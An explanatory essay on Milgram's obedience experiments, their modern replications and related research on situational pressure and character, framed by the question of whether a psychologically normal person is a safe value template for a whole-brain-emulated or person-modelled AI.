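# Situational pressure and ordinary people's moral failures

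## The question, and the terms needed to follow the evidence

Since the early 1960s, psychologists have collected evidence that ordinary people, with no record of cruelty or crime, will do serious harm when circumstances push them towards it. In the most famous experiments, volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because a man in a laboratory coat told them to go on. Other researchers have studied mock prisons, bystanders in emergencies, small temptations to cheat, and the policemen and neighbours who carried out mass killings. Nearly all of them agree that circumstances matter, but they disagree about how much, and about what a person's character still explains.

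The dispute now bears on a proposal about artificial intelligence. Some people who worry about how to give a very capable AI good goals have suggested copying the goals from a human, by building the AI on the mind of one decent, psychologically normal person. If circumstances can lead most normal people to do serious wrong, is a normal person a safe source of values for a powerful AI? The answer depends on how much circumstances change a typical person's behavior, and on how much people differ in the same circumstances.

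### Copying a person

The proposal starts from the difficulty of a more obvious plan, writing the goals down. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines more intelligent than people, Bostrom (2014) gives the example of a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness. The programmer has to define happiness, because no programming language contains the word. If the definition uses other human ideas, such as enjoyment or human potential, the programmer must define those too, until everything is expressed in arithmetic operations and addresses in the computer's memory. Nobody knows how to do this for happiness, and Bostrom sees the same difficulty with justice, freedom or human rights.

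People have values even if no one can state them, so a good enough copy of a person ought to have the same values. Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, the record of a meeting of thirty researchers, describes the hoped-for result as software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains". The *value template* is the person whose mind or values the developers copy.

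Some versions of the idea rely heavily on people being normal. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues chiefly that a copy of a randomly chosen, psychologically normal human would very probably want the original to survive, and would protect her if the copy gained supreme power. Caring about one person, the original, falls well short of treating everyone else decently. The author also concedes that torture could turn almost any copy against its original, but expects such cases to be rare.

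*Whole brain emulation* is the technology that would make the copy. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the form many people expect first. Technicians freeze a brain and go through it layer by layer, recording where the neurons are and how they connect. They then load the record into a computer model of how neurons behave. The procedure destroys the brain. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, add that the model must reproduce the brain's internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail, as well as its outward behaviour. They contrast this with a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well but will probably invent a childhood memory if you ask about one the diary leaves out. An emulation would find the memory, or report that there was none.

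Nobody is close to mapping the complete wiring of a human brain. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *A connectomics milestone*, announced a complete wiring map of the male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, the largest so far, with over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, about half a million times as many. By 2025, the largest piece of human brain mapped in comparable detail was about one cubic millimetre, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons.

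A map is also much less than a working copy. After the fly map came out, hobbyists posted videos of a simulated fly brain apparently playing a video game, and the neuroscience writer Mineault (2026) pointed out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between neurons but omits how strong each one is, how long a signal takes to cross it, and the electrical properties of the cells. Learning is even harder to copy. Most models so far hold the connections fixed, so they can't form new memories. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a copy with slightly wrong learning rules would probably drift from the original the way a person does on long-term medication, recognisable but with altered emotions and personality. Such changes would be a problem if the copy were used as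 a template for values.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date for the first human emulation and says it might take 20 to 50 years longer. The experts whose forecasts appear in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) doubted that emulations would come soon, if ever, and thought they would probably arrive after AI that matches people in all areas. Developers could make a cruder copy of a person much sooner by training an AI to predict what that person would do. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* recommends a version of this that uses recordings from the person's brain to improve the predictions. Someone would still have to choose whom to copy.

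### Situational pressure, disposition and rank order

*Situational pressure* is a feature of the circumstances, such as an order, a role, a crowd or the absence of witnesses, that makes most people in them more likely to do wrong. If a racecourse ruins one compulsive gambler and nobody else, the explanation lies mainly with the gambler. A *disposition*, or trait, is a person's lasting tendency to act in a certain way. An honest woman may lie on a bad day and still be honest, so one act, however shocking, is weak evidence of a person's character.

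It is tempting to treat the two as rivals, so that every proof of a powerful situation counts against character. Take how loudly people talk. According to *The Person-Situation Debate*, a chapter of a personality textbook, loudness of speech is one of the things that tend to stay consistent in a person from one situation to the next. Yet everybody talks more quietly in a library than at a party. Suppose four colleagues speak at these levels, in decibels:

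| | Library | Party, order kept | Party, order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 65 | 75 |
| Ben | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| Carla | 55 | 75 | 80 |
| Dev | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Average | 52.5 | 72.5 | 72.5 |

The party raises the average by 20 decibels in both versions. In the version that keeps the order, Dev is the loudest in both places and Ann the quietest, so anyone who had heard them in the library could predict who would be loudest at the party. In the scrambled version, having heard them in the library would not help. Because the average can rise by the same amount whether or not the *rank order* (who comes above whom) changes, researchers have to measure the two separately, and a strong situation does not by itself mean that character is unimportant.

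Both facts matter to anyone picking a value template. If pressure shifts everyone but keeps their order, choosing carefully helps, because Ann is still the quietest person at the party. But at 65 decibels she is louder there than Dev was in the library, so even the best of a group can fall short of an acceptable standard under pressure. If pressure scrambles the order, choosing carefully under calm conditions achieves nothing. In the extreme case, a situation is so strong that everybody does the same thing. Differences in character then can't show in that behaviour, though they may reappear as soon as the pressure eases.

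Loudness is a favourable example, perhaps too favourable. The same textbook chapter contrasts it with behaviour that serves a goal, such as trying to impress somebody, which depends more on the situation. Cheating for money or hurting a stranger on instruction looks closer to goal-directed behaviour, so we can't assume that the order found for loudness also holds for serious wrongdoing.

### How to read the numbers

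Many experiments measure the percentage of participants who do something wrong. If 30 of 50 participants cheat, the rate is 60%. With so few people this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 73%. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such studies. A change in the rate can be given in percentage points or as a percentage. A rise from 20% to 30% is ten percentage points, but it is also a 50% increase, which sounds larger.

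A *correlation*, written r, measures how closely two things go together on a scale from -1 to 1. In the earlier example, r is 1 between the library and the party that keeps the order, and 0 between the library and the scrambled party. Squaring r gives the share of the variance (the spread of scores around their average) in one thing that the other accounts for, so an r of 0.20 between an honesty questionnaire and honest behaviour accounts for only 4%. If half of all people behave honestly, and the questionnaire splits them into equal halves of high and low scorers, the same r means that 60% of the high scorers behave honestly, compared with 40% of the low scorers. In much of the argument over character, people look at one of these figures and ignore the other.

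The *standardized difference*, d, is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of scores within the groups. If people in a dark room overstate their test results by 6 points on average, people in a lit room by 5, and the spread within each group is 2 points, d is 0.5. If the overstatements follow a bell curve, the average person in the dark room then overstates their results more than about 69% of people in the lit room do. Because d slightly exaggerates differences in small samples, a variant, g, corrects for this. With ten people in each room, a d of 0.50 becomes a g of 0.48. The move from library to party has a d of about 3, which is very large, and it is the same for both parties.

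Researchers who study situations tend to report d, and those who study personality tend to report r, so anyone comparing their results needs to convert one to the other. For two groups of equal size, d = 2r/√(1 − r²). An r of 0.10 converts to a d of about 0.2, and an r of 0.25 to about 0.5.

A *meta-analysis* pools many studies of one question and gives more weight to the more precise ones. Suppose two studies of 100 people each find a d of 0.6 and 0.4, and a study of 800 finds 0.1. The plain average is 0.37, but weighting by size lowers it to 0.18. Pooling can't recover unpublished studies. Journals tend to publish striking results, and researchers often leave unremarkable ones unpublished, which is called *publication bias*. If ten equally large studies average 0.2 and only the three that found 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 are published, a meta-analysis of the published studies will give 0.5. Statisticians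 have methods for estimating what is missing, but they don't always give the same answer.

The remedy that relies least on guesswork is *replication*, which means testing the same question again on new data. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026) reports replications of 274 positive claims from 164 papers published from 2009 to 2018. Of these claims, 151 (55%) again produced a statistically significant result in the original direction. (By the usual convention, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than one time in twenty.) The median r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, so the typical effect explained less than a fifth of the variance it had originally seemed to explain. Some of that fall was bound to happen, because the team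 replicated only positive results, and any set of findings selected for being positive will include some that came out positive by luck.

Findings can also be checked without new data. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), which summarises the programme behind these replications, describes two such checks. *Reproducibility* means that the same analysis of the same data gives the same answer. Of 143 papers that researchers could test this way, 74% were reproduced at least approximately, and 54% precisely. *Robustness* means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar answer. When at least five analysts reanalysed each of 100 papers, 74% of the reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% gave a d within 0.05 of the original.

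The famous obedience and prison studies date from the 1960s and 1970s, outside this sample, so the 55% figure does not apply to them. It is still a reason to discount any single result of modest size, whether it is used to claim that a small change of circumstances transforms behaviour or that a personality score predicts it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments are the best way to isolate a cause. The researcher randomly chooses which participants receive an order to hurt someone, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else. If the groups are large enough, the researcher can attribute any sizeable difference in conduct to the order. But a typical experiment puts each participant in one situation, once. It can measure the shift in the average but not rank order, that is, whether the people who gave way would also be more likely than others to give way elsewhere.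 Participants may also suspect that nobody is really getting hurt.

Street-camera footage and historical records show real conduct, with stakes that no laboratory can match. But researchers didn't assign the circumstances, so the effect of any one of them is hard to isolate. A fight outside a crowded bar differs from one in an empty street in much more than the number of onlookers. Historians who rely on trial testimony also have to consider that killers on trial have a strong reason to blame their orders.

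To find out whether people are consistent, a researcher has to measure the same people in several situations and see whether they rank in the same order each time. Psychologists have done this many times, mostly with conduct that is safe to observe, such as punctuality, talkativeness or petty dishonesty. No ethics committee would let them put the same people through several situations that invite serious cruelty.

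## Milgram's obedience experiments and their repetitions

Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale University, did his best-known work before American universities had committees to review the ethics of research. Between August 1961 and May 1962 he ran 23 versions of one experiment on 780 people. In most versions, a scientist told a volunteer to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The share of volunteers who went on to the strongest shock ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the version.

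### The procedure at Yale

Milgram (1963) described the first version in detail in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*. He used a newspaper advertisement and letters to recruit 40 men aged 20 to 50 from in and around New Haven, who thought they were joining a study of memory and learning. They included postal clerks, high school teachers, salesmen, engineers and labourers. Each got $4.50, and the staff told him the money was his for turning up, whatever happened afterwards.

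At the laboratory each man met two others. The experimenter, stern and impassive in a grey technician's coat, was really a high school biology teacher. The second man seemed to be another volunteer but was a mild, likable 47-year-old accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part. The experimenter explained that science knew very little about how punishment affects learning, so one volunteer would be the teacher and the other the learner. The two men drew slips of paper from a hat to decide the roles. Both slips had "Teacher" written on them, so the real volunteer always became the teacher but believed he might just as easily have been the learner.

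The experimenter then strapped the learner into a chair in the next room and fixed an electrode to his wrist. When the learner asked about the shocks, the experimenter said they could be extremely painful but would cause "no permanent tissue damage".

The teacher sat at a machine with a row of 30 switches, marked from 15 to 450 volts in steps of 15. Labels above them ran from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock", and the last two switches were marked only "XXX". The machine gave the learner no shocks, but it buzzed, clicked and lit up, and before starting the teacher took a real 45-volt shock from a battery inside it. He read out pairs of words and then tested whether the learner remembered them. The learner answered by pressing one of four switches, which lit up a number on the teacher's side. After every wrong answer the teacher had to announce the voltage, give the shock, and move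 up one switch for the next mistake. The learner followed a script that gave about three wrong answers for each right one.

In this first version, the learner did not protest until 300 volts, when he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. The learner pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing more from him.

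If the teacher wanted to stop, the experimenter used four prods in order. He first said "Please continue", then that the experiment required it, then that it was absolutely essential to go on, and finally "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused, the session ended. The experimenter restarted the sequence with each new objection. Milgram counted a man as obedient if he pressed the last switch, and the *obedience rate* is the share of participants who did.

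Milgram had described the set-up to 14 Yale psychology students and asked them how 100 Americans would behave. On average they expected 1.2 of the 100 to reach 450 volts, and the highest estimate was three. In the experiment, 26 of the 40 men reached it. The other 14 all went to at least 300 volts. Five stopped after that shock and four after the next one, so most refusals came just after the learner pounded on the wall. Many of those who carried on sweated, trembled, stuttered and dug their nails into their flesh, and 14 of the 40 men had fits of nervous laughter. One man's laughter turned into a seizure so violent that the staff had to halt the session.

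### Where the 65% comes from

In the version of the experiment where the teacher heard the learner pounding but not his voice, 26 of 40 participants went to the end. This is the 65% most people know, though with so few participants the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 78%. Popular accounts usually attach the number to a later and more dramatic version, in which the teacher heard the learner complain of pain through the wall. At 150 volts the learner shouted "Experimenter, get me out of here!" and said he would no longer take part. Scientific American's *Culture of Shock*, by the psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam, gives 26 of 40 for this version. But when Nick Haslam (a different psychologist), Loughnan and Perry checked Milgram's handwritten data sheets in the Yale archive for *Meta-Milgram* (2014), they found that 25 of 40 had gone to the end.

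Surprisingly, hearing the learner shout to be let out lowered the number of teachers who went to 450 volts by only one. The pounding may already have deterred many of the teachers whom the shouting would have stopped. According to Scientific American, Milgram also ran a pilot in which the learner gave no sign of any kind, and almost every teacher went to 450 volts.

### Twenty-one versions compared

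Milgram then changed one feature after another, usually testing 40 new people each time and sometimes 20. The table gives the counts from Haslam and colleagues for the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Unless noted, the learner sat in the next room and the teacher could hear him cry out.

| What was different | Went to 450 volts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switch while the participant read the words | 37 of 40 | 92.5% |
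| Two fellow teachers urged the participant to obey | 29 of 40 | 72.5% |
| Learner pounded on the wall but did not cry out | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| Learner mentioned heart trouble | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| All participants were women | 26 of 40 | 65% |
| A second experimenter took the learner's place | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Learner cried out (the standard version) | 25 of 40 | 62.5% |
| Another volunteer, left in charge, chose the shock levels | 11 of 20 | 55% |
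| Heart trouble again, with different actors | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Heart trouble, in a dingy office in the town of Bridgeport | 19 of 40 | 47.5% |
| Learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Learner agreed to take part only if he could leave when he wanted | 16 of 40 | 40% |
| Experimenter left recorded instructions | 15 of 40 | 37.5% |
| Participant held the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 | 30% |
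| Experimenter left, giving a telephone number | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters gave opposite instructions | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Another volunteer, not in charge, suggested the levels | 4 of 20 | 20% |
| Three teachers each named a level and the lowest counted | 7 of 40 | 17.5% |
| Learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 | 15% |
| Two fellow teachers refused to go on | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Participant chose the shock level freely | 1 of 40 | 2.5% |

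In the two remaining versions, going to 450 volts meant disobeying. In one, the learner demanded more shocks while the experimenter told the teacher to stop. In the other, the experimenter and the learner swapped roles. None of the 40 participants in these two versions reached 450 volts.

A gap of 15 percentage points between two versions of Milgram's experiment may mean nothing. He ran the heart-trouble version twice at Yale, changing only the actors, and 26 of 40 participants obeyed the first time and 20 of 40 the second. In the Bridgeport office, 19 of 40 obeyed, almost the same as in the second Yale run, though textbooks often cite the drop to 47.5% there as proof that Yale's prestige made people obey.

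The differences between the top and the bottom of the table are far too large to be chance. Nobody took part twice, so comparing versions means assuming that the people in each were much alike, as they should have been if Milgram recruited them in the same way. When the learner cried out next door, 62.5% went to the end, at 450 volts, and when two fellow teachers refused, 10% did. On that assumption, at least 52.5% of people in New Haven in 1961, the difference between the two, would have obeyed in the first situation and not in the second.

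In the version shown in the bottom row, participants chose the shock level themselves, and 39 of the 40 did not use the strongest shock. A general wish to hurt the learner therefore does not explain why people went to 450 volts in the standard version.

Haslam and colleagues treated the 21 versions as a single study of 740 people, of whom 323 (43.6%) went to the end. They coded each version for 14 features, such as whether the experimenter was in the room, and used *logistic regression*, a method that estimates how each feature changes the odds of an outcome while the others stay the same. Eight of the 14 mattered. To see how much, imagine a version in which half the participants would obey, and change one feature:

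- If the experimenter gives no explicit order to raise the shocks, the estimated rate falls from 50% to about 6%.
- If two fellow teachers refuse, it falls to about 8%.
- If the learner is a friend or relative, or if two experimenters disagree, it falls to about 12%.
- If the experimenter leaves the room, it falls to about 24%.
- If somebody else presses the switch, it rises to about 90%.

Obedience also fell steadily as the learner came physically closer. In the eighth result, people seemed more willing to obey another volunteer than a scientist. This contradicts the usual account, and Haslam and colleagues suspect that it comes from overlap between the coded features. The learner's heart trouble, his condition that he be allowed to leave, the participant's sex, the prestige of the building and the presence of a second experimenter made no reliable difference. Pressure from fellow teachers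 to obey had at most a small effect.

These estimates are less reliable than one would expect from the pooled total of 740. Four of the eight features, including the defiant teachers and the friend or relative, occur in only one version each, so the regression can't separate the effect of each feature from anything else peculiar to its version. Milgram also ran the versions in sequence over nine months and did not randomly assign participants to them. Still, the overall pattern is hard to dismiss. The experimenter's features and the learner's explained about equal shares of the variation, so participants were responding to both men. Many readers never learn of this, because the ten textbooks the team surveyed mentioned fewer than eight versions each on average. None pointed out that many people continued when someone else pressed the switch, or that few did when they knew the learner.

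### Repetitions that stop at 150 volts

Most ethics committees would now reject the full procedure, but the American psychologist Jerry Burger found a compromise in 2009. According to *Obedience to Authority*, an open textbook chapter by Uzelac and Yang, he repeated the heart-trouble version but ended the session once the learner had protested at 150 volts and the participant had either refused to continue or shown that he or she would go on. He screened out people who might react badly, cut the sample shock to 15 volts, and told participants several times that they could leave and keep the money. A clinical psychologist played the experimenter and had instructions to stop at any sign of serious distress.

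Of the 40 people in Burger's main condition, 70% were ready to go past 150 volts. In Milgram's experiment, 33 of 40 (82.5%) went past that point, a difference small enough to be chance. Burger chose 150 volts because most of Milgram's participants who passed it (26 of 33, or 79%) went on to the maximum of 450. At the same rate, about 55% of Burger's participants would have reached 450 volts.

That figure is an extrapolation, and it assumes that people today would respond to the later screams and the silence as people did in 1961. Burger's precautions could also have biased the 70%. Reminding participants that they were free to leave may have made refusal easier, while the screening may have removed some of the people most likely to refuse. The 150-volt point matters because the learner demands to be released there. In Milgram's first version, the learner stayed quiet until 300 volts, and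 all 40 men went past 150.

In a second condition of Burger's study, participants saw another "teacher" refuse to continue, yet they went on about as often as those who had not seen a refusal. In Milgram's version with two defiant teachers, only 4 of 40 participants went to the end. One defiant teacher may have less influence than two, or Milgram's longer procedure may have given the example more time to take effect. Burger also found no reliable difference in obedience between men and women.

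Psychologists in Poland have since run several studies using Burger's design. Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017), in *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, tested 40 men and 40 women with ten switches instead of 30. According to PsyPost's *Conducting the Milgram experiment in Poland, psychologists show people still obey* (2017), 90% pressed the last switch. The team wanted to know whether people would be less willing to shock a woman. Participants withdrew three times as often when the learner was a woman, but only eight people withdrew in total, too few to tell whether the difference was real.

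The newest studies had almost the same problem. Grzyb, Doliński and Cantarero (2025), in *Authority Knows No Gender*, compared obedience to male and female experimenters among 80 participants. People obeyed both equally, but Petrova (2026), in *Female leaders command equal obedience in a modern replication*, reports that hardly anyone refused either experimenter. When almost everyone obeys, a study can show that the pressure is strong but can't easily show what weakens it.

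Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) pointed out in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* that Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner and never taught him anything. They had 40 participants spend about eight minutes helping the learner memorise pairs of syllables before testing him, while another 40 tested a learner who had studied alone. Of those who only tested the learner, 36 (90%) pressed the 150-volt switch, compared with 31 (77.5%) of those who had taught him. This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.13). The experimenter had to prod the teachers more often, and that difference was statistically significant. Even so, nine refusals against four are too few to support the paper's conclusion that a few minutes of teaching "tremendously influenced" behaviour.

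The Polish 90% is not strictly comparable with Burger's 70%. To spare participants, Grzyb and Dolinski removed the cry in which the learner demands to be let out, leaving grunts and then increasingly loud cries of pain. Their participants only had to press the tenth switch, whereas Burger's had to be willing to continue after the learner had withdrawn his consent. Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?* criticizes the 2017 study for using lower shock levels than Milgram's. These studies show that most people in Poland will still follow a professor's instructions to cause somebody pain, at least up to a point, but not how many would continue to 450 volts.

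### A television host in place of a scientist

In *The prescriptive power of the television host*, Beauvois, Courbet and Oberlé (2012) ran the full procedure in France, up to the highest shock, as a fake game show. They used a real television studio with a professional crew, a host and a live audience of about 100. They recruited 80 people from a consumer database, dropped four who knew of Milgram's work, and paid the rest 40 euros each. To rule out greed as a motive, they told participants that this was a trial recording with no prizes. Each participant was to ask a hidden contestant 27 questions and punish 24 scripted mistakes with shocks that rose from 20 to 460 volts. The host used prods like Milgram's and a new one, an appeal to the audience.

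*The Game of Death*, a page from a Macmillan psychology textbook, gives an obedience rate of 81%, which matches 26 of the 32 people in the standard condition. So a television presenter without scientific authority got at least as much obedience as Milgram's experimenter. With 32 people the estimate is rough, and the difference from Milgram's 65% may be chance.

In one variation, which the team had expected to weaken obedience, a production assistant ran on stage at 120 volts and demanded that the game stop because it was immoral. The host brushed the assistant aside, and most of the 19 participants carried on. As in Burger's study, a single objector made little difference. The team told another 18 participants that the recording would actually be broadcast, and that didn't lower obedience either.

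When they saw that the protest was not working, Beauvois and colleagues added a condition for the last seven people, in which the host left the stage at 80 volts. The Independent's *The electrifying power of game show hosts* reports that only 28% of them, two people, went on. That result is very weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with Milgram's result when the experimenter left the room (9 of 40). Together they are good evidence that much of the pressure depends on the authority being physically present.

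According to Beauvois and colleagues, researchers have repeated Milgram's experiment on more than 3,000 people in 12 countries, always with the same result. Haslam and colleagues call the results in the same literature mixed. The French and Polish findings on the standard procedure are closer to Beauvois and colleagues' description, but the weak effect of a lone objector fits Haslam and colleagues' view.

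### Orders at work

All these participants were new to both the task and the place. People at work know their job and its rules, so they might find it easier to refuse, though one early study suggests they might not. Beauvois and colleagues describe work by Meeus and Raaijmakers in the 1980s, in which a supposed head of personnel ordered participants to upset a job applicant during an interview, and almost all did. But these participants were still playing a role they had just been given, and the harm was psychological.

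Two studies tested nurses at work on hospital wards and reached different results. In 1966 the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues had a stranger posing as a doctor telephone nurses on duty and tell them to give a patient an unfamiliar drug at twice the maximum dose printed on the box. Hospital rules forbade taking such an order by telephone. Of 22 nurses, 21 set out to give the drug, and a researcher stopped them before they reached the patient. About half of those who complied had noticed that the dose was too high, according to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*. JoVE, a publisher of teaching material on scientific methods, reports that other nurses who read a description of the situation did not expect many to comply. They misjudged their peers, as the Yale students had.

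In 1977 Rank and Jacobson had nurses ordered to give an overdose of Valium, a drug they knew well, and let them talk to colleagues as they normally would. Only 2 of 18 nurses obeyed, according to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision notes on Get Revising. Even with samples this small, the difference between 95% obedience in Hofling's study and 11% in this one is very unlikely to be due to chance.

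JoVE attributes the change to the opportunity to discuss the order with others. That is plausible, but Rank and Jacobson also changed the drug, so the effect of consulting colleagues can't be separated from the effect of the nurses' knowledge of Valium. Nurses' attitudes to doctors may also have shifted in the eleven years between the studies. I would not take either figure as the rate at which nurses obey dangerous orders. The 1977 conditions were closer to an ordinary working day, while the 1966 conditions were closer to Milgram's laboratory, where the participant had nobody to ask and only a few minutes to decide.

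### What the design cannot show

Participants who pressed the 450-volt switch were not necessarily willing to kill. The experimenter had assured them that the shocks would do no lasting damage, and they had good reason to trust Yale University. But the labels warned of danger, and the learner had fallen silent. Participants in Milgram's first version afterwards rated the pain of the last shocks at an average of 13.42 on a 14-point scale, so most at least said they believed they were causing severe pain.

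Researchers disagree about how many participants believed the shocks were real. Haslam and colleagues report that Milgram, in his own notes, described some versions as hard for participants to take seriously. The experimenter also often went beyond his four scripted prods. *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram’s obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a new analysis of the recordings, which found that participants who counted as obedient broke the rules of the memory test most of the time.

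Some later studies drop the deception, so participants have no reason to doubt that the shocks are real. In Caspar's *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (2021), pairs of volunteers take turns receiving orders to give each other real, mildly painful shocks. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, a 2025 study of civilians and officer cadets, scanned participants' brains while they were ordered to shock another person. No participant disobeyed in its pilot studies, and the researchers saw disobedience only after they mentioned that it was possible. But a person receiving a mild shock that both participants have agreed to has much less reason to complain than Milgram's learner did, so obeying is easier to defend.

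The experiments are also a poor model of a long campaign of cruelty, because Milgram's participants faced the conflict alone and without warning, with no chance to sleep on it or talk it over. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 paper on how social psychologists have presented human nature, accepts that the experiments show the influence of situations but objects to treating them as settling what people are like. The table supports that objection, since in 12 of the 21 versions most people refused to go to the end.

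Milgram's design also has the usual limit of testing each person only once. In nearly every version some people obeyed and others refused, which may reflect lasting differences between them or only their mood that day. Burger and the Polish team gave their participants personality tests but found no clear result. In the version where someone else pressed the switch, three of the 40 participants still wouldn't read out the words to the end. These three might have refused in all the other versions too.

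## Why participants went on giving shocks

Milgram knew what raised and lowered obedience long before he could explain it. His first paper suggested several reasons why 65% of participants continued to the end but offered no theory, and it was rejected twice for that reason before it was published (Russell, 2024, *Stanley Milgram's Obedience Studies*). He settled on a theory only in his 1974 book. Since researchers gained access to his papers and tapes at Yale in the 1990s, others have argued that participants were helping a cause they believed in, that they saw through the deception, or that the experimenter coerced them.

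Whichever theory is right, participants went on partly because Milgram had looked for a setup that would make people obey. Russell writes that Milgram wanted his first official experiment to "create the strongest obedience situation" and ran pilots to find it. In the earliest, participants could see the learner through a translucent screen, and 60% went to the end. Milgram noticed that some of them looked away before giving the next shock, so he tried a solid wall. In the pilot that followed, the learner gave no sign of distress and nearly everyone obeyed. Milgram couldn't compare people or versions of the experiment when almost everyone obeyed, so he had the learner pound on the wall to bring the number down.

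Milgram built in what he called *binding factors*, features that keep people doing something they would rather not do. The payment made participants feel that they owed the experimenter something. The shocks rose by only 15 volts at a time, so a man who had just given 90 volts had little reason to balk at 105. Milgram adjusted the setting until most people, though not all, obeyed, so the 65% obedience rate can't be used to estimate how often people obey harmful orders in general.

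### Milgram's agentic state

Milgram theorized that people usually direct their own actions and feel responsible for them, but can shift into an *agentic state* under an authority they accept. In this state, they see themselves as instruments of that person's wishes and no longer feel fully responsible for what they do.

If Milgram was right that obedient participants felt like the experimenter's instruments, they should have blamed the experimenter. Milgram asked people afterwards to divide 100% of the responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Grzyb and Dolinski report that those who had refused took most of it on themselves, while those who had gone to the end gave the experimenter only slightly more than they took. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend Milgram's theory, reply that people had had time for self-reproach by then and may have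 felt differently while giving the shocks. If so, the ratings can't support the theory either. Uzelac and Yang add that participants were far from emotionally detached, but this is a weaker objection, since a person can feel like someone else's instrument and still hate what he is doing.

The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar has tried to measure people's *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of one's own actions, while they act. When people press a key and hear a tone a moment later, they judge the gap to be shorter if they moved voluntarily than if the movement was involuntary. Researchers treat the amount of shortening, called *temporal binding*, as an indirect measure of the sense of agency. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain* (2016), Caspar, Christensen and colleagues had pairs of volunteers give each other real, mildly painful shocks for small payments,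 sometimes as they chose and sometimes on the experimenter's orders. Binding was weaker under orders, although the finger movement was the same. Recordings of the brain's electrical activity also showed a weaker response to the outcome, which the team described as "a passive mode of processing", according to Discover's *Milgram Revisited*.

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) added a volunteer in the role of commander and found a reduced sense of agency in commanders as well as in the people they commanded. The sense of agency that people lose when they follow orders does not seem to pass to whoever gives the orders. People in a chain of command can therefore, it seems, cause harm together without any of them feeling that they fully caused it.

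The effect on binding is small, however, and doesn't always appear. In *The obedient mind and the volitional brain*, Caspar, Beyer and colleagues (2021) tested 25 people at an ordinary computer, who underestimated the gap between action and outcome by 192 milliseconds when choosing freely and by 176 under orders, an effect size (d) of 0.18. Another 25 people did the task inside a brain scanner and showed no average difference between free choice and orders. The team suspects that the orders had less force because the experimenter was in another room, as in Milgram's telephone version.

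Orders had a much larger effect when the researchers simply asked people in the scanner how responsible they felt, lowering their ratings by 63%. That may reflect sound judgement rather than an altered state. The orders to shock or not to shock came at random, and a person who presses the button someone else has picked really is less responsible for the choice. The drop in binding also appeared whether or not the order was to give a shock, so it seems to come from following instructions in general rather than from hurting people.

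These experiments also don't show that a weakened sense of agency makes people obey, because almost everyone obeyed. Participants in the scanner disobeyed an average of 1.4 of 48 orders. Later work did produce refusals. In *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, officer cadets refused less often than civilians, but those who did refuse showed a weaker sense of agency than civilians who refused, so people can apparently refuse orders without a strong sense of agency.

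In the 2021 experiment, each shock earned the giver five pence. When participants were free to choose, they gave an average of about 26 shocks out of a possible 48, but one person gave a single shock and another gave all 48. Under orders, nearly everyone gave about the 24 shocks that the experimenter asked for. The orders barely changed the average, but they hid large differences between people.

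### What the experimenter's words did

Grzyb and Dolinski report that the first three of Milgram's four prods generally got people to continue, while the fourth, "You have no other choice, you must go on", always ended in refusal. The fourth was the most like an order, so it should have worked best if participants were waiting for orders.

In The Open University's *‘Please continue’*, the psychologist David Kaposi reports from tapes of 140 sessions that the experimenter used the mildest prod, "Please continue", far more often than any other, and that participants almost always went on. After one woman gave 405 volts, the learner, who had been screaming, made no sound. She asked whether he was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and after a silence she gave 420 volts. When the experimenter argued instead, participants tended to leave at once. Kaposi found almost no attempts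 to inspire or bully participants, and believes the phrase worked by dismissing every worry.

Critics of the agentic state rely heavily on the fourth prod, and Grzyb and Dolinski give two replies. First, a polite request from a person in charge is already a command to subordinates. Second, the fourth prod contradicted a promise that participants could withdraw, which gave them a reason to rebel. The second reply fits the modern studies better than Milgram's first version, because the modern studies make that promise explicitly, while Milgram's staff promised only that participants could keep their money.

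The experimenter used the fourth prod only on people who had just resisted the first three, and he argued only with people who were already objecting. Those people were more likely to quit whatever he said, so their quitting doesn't show that orders work worse than requests. To test that, a researcher would have to randomly assign participants to hear one or the other.

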